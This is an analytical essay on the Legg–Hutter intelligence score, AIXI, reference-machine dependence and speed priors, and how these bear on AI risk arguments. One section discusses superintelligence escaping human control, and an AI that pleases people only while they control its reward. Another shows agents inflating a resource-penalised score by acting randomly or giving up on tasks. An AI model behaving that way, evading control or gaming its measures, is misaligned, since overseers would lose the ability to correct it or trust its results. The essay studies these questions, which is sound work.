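Most of the claims that matter for a risk argument don't depend on calculating the score. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, and they can't rule out that it will keep accelerating. They start from an estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. To get this, they multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then round the result, 11.25, down to 10.

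To estimate ability from computing power, Genewein and colleagues rely on scaling laws, formulas fitted to the benchmark results of models of different sizes. These have predicted the performance of much larger models from the same family very well, though they have failed in other settings. The report also cites "benchmark stitching", a statistical method for putting results from different benchmarks on one scale. This is evidence about real systems, but none of it is expressed as a Legg–Hutter score. Genewein and colleagues think of AI progress as a rise in a "hypothetical" Legg–Hutter score, or in performance on some other very broad set of tasks.

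The choice of units matters for premises about growth because no score can be higher than AIXI's, so any growth that continues for long enough has to flatten out on this scale. If, hypothetically, every tenfold increase in effective computing power halved the distance between a system's score and AIXI's, and the distance started at 0.4, then ten years at the estimated rate would multiply computing power by ten billion and shrink the distance to about 0.0004. Half of the total gain would come in the first year, and the score would hardly move in the last few years, even though the machines might be transforming the world throughout.

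AIXI is also a poor model of a system that improves itself. It already has the highest possible score, and in the standard theory it considers only computable environments, so it can't consider a world that contains AIXI. An AI system that rewrites its own code, or plans for the possibility of being switched off, has to treat itself as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues list this limitation among the theory's shortcomings, but say a 2025 extension addresses it.

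Comparison premises face a different problem. According to the report, the score of ideal algorithms rises smoothly with computing power, but the abilities of concrete systems may be "jagged", far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Two systems with similar scores might excel at different things, one at molecular biology and the other at persuading people, and any dangers they posed would differ. So even if we had the scores, we would want to know more about each system's abilities.

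Genewein and colleagues say that designing a finite, practical benchmark for general intelligence above the human level is an unsolved problem. They propose several candidates, including competitions between AI systems and tests of how well a system compresses data. For now, they could not check a claim that a system has a higher Legg–Hutter score than any human.

### Engines, pendulums and AIXI

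Google DeepMind's 2026 report admits that scalable algorithms are hard to derive from the theory of AIXI. It suggests that the theory is perhaps like thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) made a similar comparison, calling AIXI the "perfect rolling sphere" of the theory of advanced agents.

The comparison with an ideal engine is a fair defence against the complaint that nobody can build AIXI, since nobody can build an ideal engine either. But idealisations are so useful in physics because we usually know which way they err and by how much. The simplest textbook formula for the period of a pendulum assumes that the swings are tiny. If a pendulum swings 20 degrees to each side, its period is about 0.8% longer than the formula predicts, and physicists can calculate the correction for other angles too.

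Thermodynamics also gives engineers a limit they can calculate. An engine that takes in heat at 900 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most two thirds of the heat into work. If a real engine running between these temperatures turns 40% of the heat into work, it achieves 60% of what is possible.

Every real system scores lower than AIXI, but we can't calculate either score, so we can't tell whether a particular system has reached 60% of the maximum or 6%. AIXI is also certain to do better only on average over all computable environments. A specialised system can beat it at the tasks that interest us, whereas no heat engine can beat the Carnot limit for the temperatures it works between.

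The theory does include an estimate of error, but only for the ideal predictor. According to *On the Computability of AIXI*, if a forecaster who knows exactly how the data arise makes E errors, Solomonoff prediction makes at most E errors plus a constant times √E. When the informed forecaster makes 100 errors, the extra is at most 10 times that constant. At 10,000 errors, it is at most 100 times the constant, which is a tenth as large relative to E. This limits how much the ideal predictor loses by starting out ignorant. To use the ideal as physicists do, we would need to know how much a real system loses by not being the ideal predictor.

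Genewein and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a general estimate of this kind exists, using compression as their example. Reproducing a string exactly takes a program of some minimum length, and shorter programs can only approximate the string. There is no general way to predict how close the approximation will be at each length. It might improve steadily as we allow longer programs, or hardly improve until one particular length and then improve a great deal. We have to run the programs to find out. Because prediction and compression are closely related, Genewein and colleagues expect the same to hold for AI systems that predict.

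The report makes a similar point about chess. Perfect play would require searching more positions than even ASI could examine, but programs play superbly while searching far fewer. Knowing that perfection is out of reach doesn't help us predict how close a method that uses little computation will get. One open question at the end of the report is how to predict how good an approximation can be for a given amount of computing power.

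Of the three kinds of premise, the score can support limit premises when we use it as an ideal. Growth premises and comparisons between a real system and a person require an estimate of the error, which nobody knows how to make.

### What a limit can do in an argument about risk

Fox and Shulman (2010) had already used AIXI, a limit case that no one expects to meet, in an argument about risk. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, they argued against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would treat people well. They considered whether such a machine might find that kindness benefits it, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They thought that none of these was likely to be enough unless the machine's designers planned for it.

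AIXI is a good counterexample to the hope that every agent above some level of intelligence would be benevolent. AIXI has the highest score of all, so it would have to be benevolent too. But it pursues whatever its environment rewards, and some computable environments reward cruelty. We can make this argument without knowing AIXI's score or any other agent's.

Müller and Cannon would object. They note that AIXI cannot revise its reward function, so anyone who takes it as the model of intelligence has already chosen an instrumental notion of intelligence. Someone who thinks real superintelligence includes reflecting on one's goals can deny that AIXI is an example of it.

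The argument also leaves open how real machines would behave. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Lincoln Cannon (2010; not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) summarised a talk by Fox, who attributes instrumental kindness to other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward, which we may not have over a superintelligence. AIXI would probably learn to please people in an environment where they controlled its reward, but would have no reason to in one where they didn't. Which environment resembles our future depends on facts about actual machines and institutions.

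In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both as impractical theoretical agents such as AIXI and as physically possible agents in our universe. He recognises that the claim about physically possible agents needs its own argument.

A very high score also leaves open how a program will behave in our world. Suppose a program scores within a millionth of AIXI, and a thousand random-looking bits of observation are enough to distinguish our world from nearly all others. We could alter the program to do nothing once it has seen those bits. Before it has observed anything, the probability of that sequence is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the change barely lowers its score. We could make it ruthless instead with as little effect on the score. Almost any conduct in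 our world is therefore compatible with an almost perfect score, which a defender of the orthogonality thesis would welcome. But the singularity claim also requires a superintelligent machine to be out of human control, and the machine that does nothing would cause no trouble.

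## The choice of reference machine and the dilemma for computable approximations

Every Legg–Hutter score depends on the choice of reference machine, but Legg and Hutter never name a particular one. They rely mostly on a theorem that makes the choice look unimportant.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Switching machines adds at most the length of an interpreter to any K. Since this works in both directions, the values of K for any two universal machines differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This is the invariance theorem.

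For long strings this is a strong guarantee. If the constant is 200 bits, two machines' values of K for a string differ by at most 0.02% when K is about a million bits. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines, and 200 bits is certainly small, since an interpreter that fits in 25 typed characters would be very short.

The Legg–Hutter score weights each environment by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. If switching reference machines can add up to 200 bits to K, it can divide an environment's weight by as much as 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. For an agent that scores 0.6 on one machine, the invariance theorem then guarantees only a score of at least about 4 × 10⁻⁶¹ on the other. Since scores always lie between 0 and 1, this guarantee rules out almost nothing.

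The theorem also doesn't guarantee that two machines rank agents in the same order. Suppose the coin game has a K of 10 bits and the maze a K of 210 on machine U, and these values are swapped on machine V. Neither value changes by more than 200 bits, so this is consistent with the theorem. Agent A earns the full reward in the coin game and nothing in the maze, and agent B does the opposite. Counting only these two environments, A's score is 2²⁰⁰ times B's on U, and the ratio is reversed on V.

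Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* why the invariance theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. For any two fixed machines, the values of K per digit converge as strings get longer, but for a fixed string, we can choose machines whose values of K differ by any amount. The Legg–Hutter score gives a lot of weight to environments with very short descriptions, and for those a constant of 200 bits can be larger than K itself.

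Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the choice to simple machines, for instance by capping the number of states and symbols. They expect that switching from one simple machine to another would change the scores of highly intelligent agents only slightly. That may be right, but a slight change can still reverse the order of two agents whose scores are close, such as 0.970 and 0.972.

### Bad universal priors

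A universal prior gives some starting weight to every computable environment, and choosing one amounts to choosing a reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how much damage a bad choice can do.

A small version of one of their constructions needs only ten extra bits. Take an ordinary machine and the AIXI that is optimal on it, and suppose that this AIXI's first action is to go left. On a new machine, the one-bit program 0 describes a fork in the road, where an agent that goes left never gets any reward and an agent that goes right gets the maximum. Every other program must begin with ten 1s, and the new machine runs the rest of it just as the ordinary machine would. The new machine can still describe every environment with at most ten more bits than the ordinary machine needs, but the fork now has a weight of 1/2 and all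 the other environments together have at most 1/1024. The AIXI from the ordinary machine goes left and scores at most 1/1024, while a program that always goes right scores at least 1/2.

Leike and Hutter prove more generally that, for any margin, however small, there is a machine on which this AIXI scores within that margin of 0 while some other agents score within that margin of 1.

Leike and Hutter also prove the converse, in which AIXI is built on a bad machine and tested on an ordinary one. The construction works for any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The bad machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary blend of all environments while the agent does nothing, but stops all reward forever once the agent does anything else. Suppose this environment starts with 100 times the weight of the ordinary blend. While AIXI does nothing, the two give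 the same forecasts, so no observation changes the odds of 100 to 1. Any other action is then worth at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, so AIXI keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than 1/100 of the maximum from that. They call this a dogmatic prior, because the expected punishment keeps AIXI following an arbitrary policy. By choosing a bad enough policy, they can bring AIXI's score on the ordinary machine as close as they like to the lowest possible. With a suitable margin, they also get a machine on which doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

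A third construction gives every agent the same score. It assumes a finite lifetime of m rounds, and every program on the machine begins with m bits that determine whether to swap the agent's actions in each round. For every program that rewards going left in the first round, an equally long one rewards going right, and the same holds for every sequence of actions. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if we lengthen the agent's life without changing the machine.

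For any two agents that act differently, such as a person and an AI system, one reference machine ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. We have seen that some computable environment favours whichever agent we choose. We can pick a machine that gives that environment a one-bit program and lengthens the programs for all other environments until their combined weight is too small to change the ranking. If the agents differ only late, when little reward is left, this takes more than ten extra bits, but still a finite number.

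When Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective", they mean that it depends on the choice of reference machine. Once we choose one, every agent has a definite score. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they think it may still serve as a gold standard.

### Neth's dilemma

This problem affects prediction less, because new data can correct a bad start. Leike and Hutter note that when Solomonoff prediction is applied to a sequence generated by a program, changing the machine changes the number of wrong forecasts by at most a constant. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth grants that this kind of answer has some force but argues that its defenders can't combine it with their usual answer to uncomputability.

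Suppose we have seen a string of ten zeros. On a natural machine, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by endless ones, so we should expect another zero. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's colour "grue". A thing is grue if we have already observed it and it is green, or if we haven't yet observed it and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, and which description is simpler depends on the language we start with.

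Defenders of Solomonoff prediction reply that the two forecasters will come to agree. Neth bases this reply on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Suppose two forecasters, p and q, each give every finite string of digits a positive probability, and q gives a positive probability to every event that p does. Then, with probability 1 according to p, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as both see more of the same digits. Solomonoff forecasters on different machines meet these conditions because, by the invariance theorem, the probability that one gives to a string is always at least some fixed fraction, perhaps 2⁻²⁰⁰, of the probability that the other gives it. That fraction invalidated comparisons of scores, but it doesn't prevent eventual agreement, because it stays the same however much data comes in.

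Convergence may take a very large amount of data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the choice of machine as an issue only for "short" sequences, but notes that for any short sequence we can find a machine that predicts whatever continuation we like. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, add that a universal prior can distribute its probability in any way over sequences of any length fixed in advance. So there is a machine for which even a billion digits of data is too few. Neth sets this worry aside and grants that convergence in the limit gives Solomonoff prediction a kind of objectivity.

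We can approximate the uncomputable measure by limiting the time we spend searching for short programs. But any forecaster we can run is computable, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable forecaster there is a computable sequence it never learns to predict.

For example, suppose a forecaster uses Laplace's rule. After n digits, k of which were 1s, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next digit is 1. We write a sequence by always choosing the digit to which the forecaster gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie.

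| Digits so far | Forecast probability of 1 | Digit we write |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

This sequence is easy to continue, but the forecaster never assigns the correct next digit a probability above 1/2. It assigns the first six digits together a probability of 1/140, which is lower than the 1/64 from tossing a coin. Each further digit at least halves that probability, so the forecaster assigns the infinite sequence a probability of zero.

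For any computable forecaster, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next digit to be the one the forecaster gives the lower probability. Since the forecaster is a program, this procedure is a program too, so the sequence is computable. The procedure fails against Solomonoff prediction because no program can always tell which digit has the lower Solomonoff probability.

Different forecasters can have different blind spots. Suppose a second forecaster gives half of its initial probability to endless alternation, 010101 and so on, and divides the other half according to Laplace's rule. It handles the first one's blind spot easily but has its own, which begins 10010101. As both receive more of the alternating sequence, the second's probability that the alternation will go on forever approaches 1 while the first's stays at zero, so more data moves them towards the largest possible disagreement.

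The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to this pair, because the second forecaster gives positive probability to an event that the first rules out. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that whenever p gives positive probability to an event that q rules out, p must also give positive probability to p and q ending up in maximal disagreement. One computable approximation to Solomonoff prediction can give positive probability to an event that another rules out, whether they start from different machines or approximate the same machine in different ways.

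So we can't rely on both replies at once. The effect of the choice of reference machine disappears in the limit for the uncomputable forecasters, but nobody can use them, and nothing guarantees that it disappears for computable approximations.

We could require all acceptable approximations to give positive probability to the same events, which would restore the convergence theorem. Neth replies that they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, although Solomonoff prediction was supposed to assume only that the data are computable. A defender could also say that the uncomputable prior represents their real beliefs and that the approximation is only a tool for calculation. Neth doubts that a physical agent, human or machine, can have an uncomputable prior.

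Sterkenburg also argues that someone who uses better and better estimates of an uncomputable forecast must eventually stop and act on one. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and has a blind spot. If no computable rule does, the method is out of practical reach.

### The debate in 2026

In a March 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method can be universal, because Putnam's two requirements, learning every computable pattern and being computable, are incompatible. Sterkenburg is also sceptical of Solomonoff prediction as an ideal for machine learning. Any computable method, even the Laplace forecaster in the table, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff prediction under some choice of reference machine and search limits. Describing machine learning as a path towards the ideal therefore rules out nothing, and engineers advised to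 approximate the ideal still don't know which of infinitely many forecasters to approximate. Arguments for a particular machine, Sterkenburg writes, "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", the assumptions a learner starts with.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that there is no absolute notion of simplicity, but they think the theory can do without one. Past success can't justify a learner's starting assumptions, since learning from past success needs starting assumptions too, so they propose favouring whatever is accessible from the learner's current position. For example, the text of *Hamlet* takes many bits to write out, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with one short command. They prove that a forecaster can outperform Solomonoff prediction from such a position only to the extent that its own code already contains information about the data. They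 also see some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate this kind of prediction.

Sterkenburg would presumably answer that the vantage point is one more inductive bias. This may not matter much for prediction, because a forecaster already has a vantage point and can reason from it. But a score that compares two agents with different vantage points has to use one agent's vantage point or a third one.

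### From prediction to the score

Neth's argument is about prediction. Applying it to the Legg–Hutter score requires steps that Neth does not take and gives a somewhat different result.

The convergence reply fails for the score even if we could compute it. The score is calculated from the start of an agent's life, so no data arrive to bring the scores on two machines together. More computing time doesn't close the gap either. If an agent scores 0.7 on one machine and 0.3 on another, longer calculations only bring each estimate closer to the score on its own machine.

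We could use data by starting every agent after the same long history and updating the weights of all environments to fit it. The weights from two machines would then come to give the same predictions about the consequences of actions that occur in the history, but not necessarily about other actions. For example, the dogmatic prior fits everything that happens to an agent that does nothing, and it differs from the ordinary machine's prior only in its predictions of what would happen if the agent did something. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration and mention an agent that explores enough to escape its prior. On any machine, the average gap between this agent's expected reward and the best available reward shrinks to zero. But the agent has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling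 into a trap, where the best available reward may be very low.

Once the reference machine is fixed, uncomputability does less harm to the score than to prediction. Any computable list of environments that never stall leaves out some computable environment, by an argument much like Putnam's. Leaving one out lowers the score by at most that environment's weight, which is tiny if the environment is complicated, whereas a forecaster may have to predict the very sequence it rules out. On the wider definition of the score, which includes programs that stall, the lower bounds from any two exhaustive searches approach the same number.

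Uncomputability and the choice of reference machine are therefore independent problems. Even if we could compute K for any string on any machine, and so compute the weights, we would still not know which machine to use.

If someone making a risk argument doesn't specify the reference machine, they can equivocate again, because the claim that a system outscores us might be true on one machine while the claim that it's far below the limit is true on another.

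### Fixing the machine by convention

An obvious remedy is to agree on one reference machine, as we agreed on the metre. Every comparison would then have a single meaning and be either true or false.

The analogy with length is weak, however. Switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so the longer of two objects stays longer. Changing the reference machine multiplies each environment's weight by a different number, so it can reverse the ranking of two agents.

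A better comparison is the decathlon, in which officials use tables to turn times and distances in ten events into points. Under the tables used in 1984, Daley Thompson and Jürgen Hingsen shared the world record with 8,798 points. Under the tables that replaced them, the same performances put Thompson 15 points ahead. The tables are still useful because everybody knows them before the competition starts and officials choose them with some idea of what an all-round athlete should be able to do.

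A convention about reference machines could work in the same way if people chose the machine before seeing how particular systems score on it. But it would settle only what the word "intelligence" means. The singularity claim also holds that humans could not control a superintelligent machine, so its defenders need high scores to correlate with the ability to outwit people. On the machine with the fork, high scores correlate with turning right. We would have to give reasons to expect high scores on the chosen machine to correlate with outwitting people, and those reasons would be about the tasks it favours.

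### Looking for a natural machine

Perhaps some machines are natural and others, like the fork machine, are not. Most people would agree about the fork machine, but nobody has found a general test of naturalness. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller (not the Müller who wrote with Cannon) tried making a machine more probable the more easily other machines can imitate it, and looked for a set of probabilities that this rule leaves unchanged. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no such set exists.

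They also consider accepting only machines that have short interpreters to and from some trusted machine. We would still have to choose the trusted machine, and the requirement can still admit the problematic ones. The fork machine imitates the ordinary one with a ten-bit interpreter, and the interpreter in the other direction only has to describe the fork and the rule about ten 1s. For the dogmatic prior, the size of the interpreter grows with the complexity of the rule that we want AIXI to follow. Doing nothing is a very simple rule, so the interpreter for it can be short.

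According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, agreeing on a natural machine is equivalent to agreeing on a natural way of encoding things, which seems easier but leaves the core problem in place. The treatise recommends putting prior knowledge, ideally all of science, in front of the data so that the sequence is no longer short. This is sensible for forecasting. Applied to the intelligence measure, it would give more weight to environments that science describes briefly. That might bring the measure closer to what we care about, but an agent's score would then depend on whose account of science we used.

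*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) takes the physical universe as the reference machine and defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. This has some appeal for a risk argument because it ties simplicity to the world in which the risk would arise, but finding the smallest machine for a task looks no easier than finding the shortest program. The paper also reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine but rejected it for containing no prior information, since he thought subjectivity was a desirable feature of the theory.

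*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that claims about how well a program alone performs are bound to be subjective, because hardware has to interpret the program before it does anything. Bennett instead treats an agent as part of its environment and prefers the policy that leaves the most possibilities open, rather than the simplest one. This avoids using program lengths. But the proof that this preference is best assumes that all tasks are equally likely and that the "abstraction layer", roughly the vocabulary in which a body can register and affect the world, is fixed. Changing the vocabulary changes which tasks exist, so someone still has to choose a vocabulary, although that choice may be easier to justify for a particular robot than the choice of a programming language.

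In practice, researchers pick a simple reference machine and check whether the results look sensible. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) did this with the first machine it tried.

### Comparisons that hold on many machines

We could also avoid choosing a reference machine by accepting only claims that are true whichever machine we use. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, discuss a theory that does this, which Müller defends and McQueen disputes. Under this theory, an observer's next experience is a matter of chance, with probabilities like those of Solomonoff prediction, and only statistical claims that don't depend on the machine count.

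Requiring a comparison to hold on every reference machine would rule out all Legg–Hutter comparisons between agents that behave differently, since for any such pair some machine reverses the order. A weaker rule would require a comparison to hold only on machines with interpreters of at most c bits to and from a trusted machine. Switching between the trusted machine and one of these can multiply or divide each environment's weight by at most 2ᶜ. Suppose that on the trusted machine agent A gains 0.03 over B in the environments where A does better, and B gains 0.01 over A in the others. With c = 1, A's advantage could shrink to 0.015 and B's could grow to 0.02, which would put B ahead. A is sure to stay ahead only if its advantage is more than 4ᶜ times B's, which is about a million times for ten-bit interpreters.

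The scores of a capable AI system and a person are unlikely to differ by a factor of a million, since each would do better than the other in some environments. An advantage that large would be easy to notice without a score.

Another option is to accept many ways of comparing agents. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats environments as voters who each prefer the agent that earns more reward from them, and shows how infinitely many voters can reach a consistent verdict without a dictator. An agent that wins in one electorate may lose in another. Alexander lists machine-dependence as a fault of the Legg–Hutter score but counts the variety of electorates as an advantage, because different electorates might measure different types of intelligence. That seems reasonable in a theory of intelligence, but an argument with several premises would have to use the same electorate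 throughout. Alexander also notes that the interesting electorates depend on a mathematical object that exists but that nobody can construct explicitly.

Claims about limits depend much less on the choice of machine. On every machine, no agent scores higher than that machine's own AIXI. If rewards can go on forever, no program equals it either, so the argument from the previous section also holds on every machine. Provided that human behaviour is computable, some program outscores every human who has ever lived. But no single program does so on every machine, because any program that behaves differently from a given person scores below that person on some machine.

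## Versions of the score that charge for computing time

The Legg–Hutter score leaves out computing time in two places. An environment keeps its full weight even if its program needs a billion years to produce each observation, and an agent keeps its full score even if it needs a billion years to choose each action. Counting the environments' computing time can make their weights computable, while counting the agent's makes the score depend on what a system can do with the time and hardware it has. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) treats these as separate changes to the definition, and either can be made without the other.

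### Charging the environments

Nobody can compute a string's Kolmogorov complexity in general, because a short program that is still running may yet print the string. Levin complexity, Kt, gets around this by counting running time as well as length. It adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the program takes, and a string's Kt is the lowest such total for any program that prints it. Doubling the running time therefore raises the total by as much as adding one bit to the program.

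*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a search that finds Kt. In round k, we run every program of at most k bits and give a program of n bits 2^(k−n) steps. A program has time to print the string in round k only if its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is at most k. We stop after the first round in which any program prints the string, and Kt is the lowest such sum among the programs that printed it. Programs that are still running have sums above k, so they can't beat it.

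The search always ends, but it can take a very long time. The first k rounds take 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2 steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish 60 rounds in a little over two minutes, and 100 rounds in about eight million years.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies a similar penalty to prediction. Schmidhuber explains in *The New AI* (2003) that it favours the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. It assumes that the combined probability of all strings that no program can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, a program of n bits that takes t steps adds 2^(−2n)/t to the probability of the string it prints. They propose a variant that counts each bit of length once instead of twice, so that the program adds 2^(−n)/t, which equals 2^(−(n + log₂ t)).

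Schaul and colleagues suggest restating the Legg–Hutter score with the speed prior in place of Solomonoff's. They don't work this version out. Instead they take a formula like Kt, in which an environment's complexity is the length of its description plus the logarithm of its expected computing time, and apply it to games. (The anytime intelligence test also builds on Kt, and the C-test uses it to grade the difficulty of its questions.)

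Computing time is harder to define for environments than for strings, because an environment's computing time can depend on what the agent does. In one of Schaul and colleagues' examples, a simulated world takes longer to update when the agent jumps into a liquid than when it stands still. If the weights depended on the computing time each agent caused, the same environment could have different weights for different agents. Schaul and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every episode ends and timing one episode with an agent that acts at random. This is a sensible convention, but it would underestimate the computing time of a game whose later levels take the most computing, since a random player rarely reaches them.

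### How the charge changes a ranking

Suppose A and B are the only environments. The program for A is 10 bits long and takes 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. The program for B is 16 bits long and takes 2⁴ steps, or 16. No other program for either environment is shorter or has a lower cost.

Suppose program A is 10 bits long and runs for 2²⁰ steps, while program B is 16 bits long and runs for 2⁴ steps. K depends only on length, so it favours A by 2⁶, or 64 to 1. Kt adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time, so A scores 10 + 20 = 30 and B scores 16 + 4 = 20, which favours B by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Schmidhuber's speed prior also favours B, but only by 16 to 1.

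One agent earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and a second earns 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, their scores are as follows.

| Weighting | Weight of A to weight of B | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 64 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Kt | 1 to 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 1 to 16 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

We know everything about both environments and both agents, so these numbers are exact. The rankings differ because the weightings define different quantities.

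Schaul and colleagues mention that there are many other ways to trade length against time. If we divided each weight by the square root of the running time, B would outweigh A by 4 to 1, but with the cube root A would outweigh B by about 1.6 to 1. We could also leave out environments that take too long. With a limit of a thousand steps, only B would remain, and the second agent would win by 0.9 to 0.1. With a limit of two million steps, both would remain, and the first agent would win by 0.89 to 0.11, as it does with K.

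One reason to prefer a gradual penalty for computing time to a fixed limit is that we don't have to guess how slow the relevant programs will be. Filan and colleagues compare their speed prior with Vladimir Vovk's 1989 method, which requires us to fix limits on program length and running time in advance and predicts well only for sources within those limits. The speed prior gives slow programs less weight but never excludes them, though we still have to choose the rate of the penalty.

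The choice of reference machine also matters more with Kt. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to K, but it can also change running times, and may affect slow programs more than fast ones. Suppose the programs for A and B keep their lengths on a new machine, but each takes the square of its original number of steps. A now takes 2⁴⁰ steps and B takes 2⁸, so B's advantage grows from 1,024:1 to about 67 million:1.

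A version with a fixed charge has an exact definition, and a program can compute its weights. It also gives "more intelligent" a single meaning, as long as everyone uses the same charge and the same machine. But a result about one version may not hold for another. AIXI has the highest score when we weight environments by K, which does not show that it has the highest score when we weight them by Kt. Schaul and colleagues describe a counterpart of AIXI that uses the speed prior and can predict expected reward to any accuracy in finite time, although Genewein and colleagues say that such versions "remain impractical". An argument would equivocate if it took its premise about the limit from AIXI and its premise about comparisons from Kt.

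### Charging the agent

Computable weights don't limit how much computing the agent itself does. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) illustrates this with the RSA system, in which anyone who knows two large prime numbers can easily decode a message, but the sender and everyone else see only the primes' product. In the example, an environment picks the primes, shows the agent their product and a coded message, and rewards the agent for decoding it.

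An environment could give an agent the product of large primes and reward it for finding them. The environment's program is short and runs quickly, so its weight would not be particularly low whether based on K or Kt. AIXI would have little trouble with this environment, because the product determines the primes, which leaves very little to learn, and the time AIXI takes to find them doesn't count. But no known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a reasonable time if they are large enough. A program that searched for longer than the age of the universe would therefore earn a reward that no practical agent could, and the Legg–Hutter score would count that reward in full even with weights based on Kt.

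Ben Goertzel proposed a way of charging the agent. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, introduced "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", and Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives this formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g,μ) · τ(T) · (η(Q)/Q) · V(μ,g,T,π)

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g, stretches of time T and amounts of resources Q. The terms have the following meanings:

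- ν(μ) is the weight of the environment, which need not depend on K.
- γ(g,μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment.
- τ(T) is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length, and 0 if it doesn't.
- V(μ,g,T,π) is the reward that agent π can expect over that period when it has that goal.
- η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources along the way.

Without η(Q)/Q, the formula gives what Goertzel calls pragmatic general intelligence. This already differs from the Legg–Hutter score because the agent receives goals separately from the environment, and the goal determines the reward. That is closer to how goals are understood in the orthogonality thesis. But someone has to choose γ, and if γ gives making paperclips no weight, skill at it adds nothing to an agent's score.

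Dividing by Q does not make the score computable. If ν(μ) is 2^(−K(μ)), the weights are still uncomputable. With a different ν, the weights may be computable, whether or not we divide by Q.

Schaul and colleagues call this kind of penalty "seriously flawed" because a "hyperactive" agent can exploit it by acting very fast and at random. Suppose a careful agent earns a reward of 0.9 using 1,000 units of resources, and a hyperactive one earns 0.01 using one unit. Dividing reward by resources gives the careful agent a score of 0.0009 and the hyperactive one 0.01, about eleven times as much.

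An agent can also raise its score by giving up on some tasks. Suppose the careful agent tosses a coin before each task and, on heads, gives up after one unit of computing time and earns no reward. Its average reward halves to 0.45, but the formula multiplies this by the average of 1/Q, which rises from 0.001 to about 0.5. Its score therefore rises from 0.0009 to about 0.225, making it about 250 times as intelligent by this measure.

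Goertzel treats time, memory and energy as a single number for simplicity, and the exchange rate between them can change a ranking too. Suppose agents A and B earn the same reward, but A uses ten seconds and one gigabyte while B uses one second and ten gigabytes. B uses less overall if a second counts as much as two gigabytes, but A does if a gigabyte counts as much as two seconds. Goertzel also mentions treating low use of each resource as a separate objective alongside achieving goals. We would then not need an exchange rate, but we couldn't rank these two agents.

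Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same time budget. The agent first practises in an environment without its rewards counting, and decides when to switch to the scored phase. Its result is the average reward per completed episode in that phase, so rushing through more episodes doesn't help. An agent that never switches gets zero.

A budget removes the incentive to act at random as fast as possible, but the ranking may still depend on the budget's size. A program that earns 0.6 after either a minute or an hour would beat one that earns 0.1 after a minute and 0.9 after an hour if the budget were a minute, but would lose to it if the budget were an hour. The unit also matters. Schaul and colleagues suggest counting processor instructions, so that results don't depend on the hardware. That works for comparing two programs, but we can't count a person's processor instructions.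 To compare a person with a machine, we would probably have to use a clock, and the same program could then rank below the person when it runs on a laptop and above the person when it runs in a data centre.

### AIXItl is an agent, not a measure

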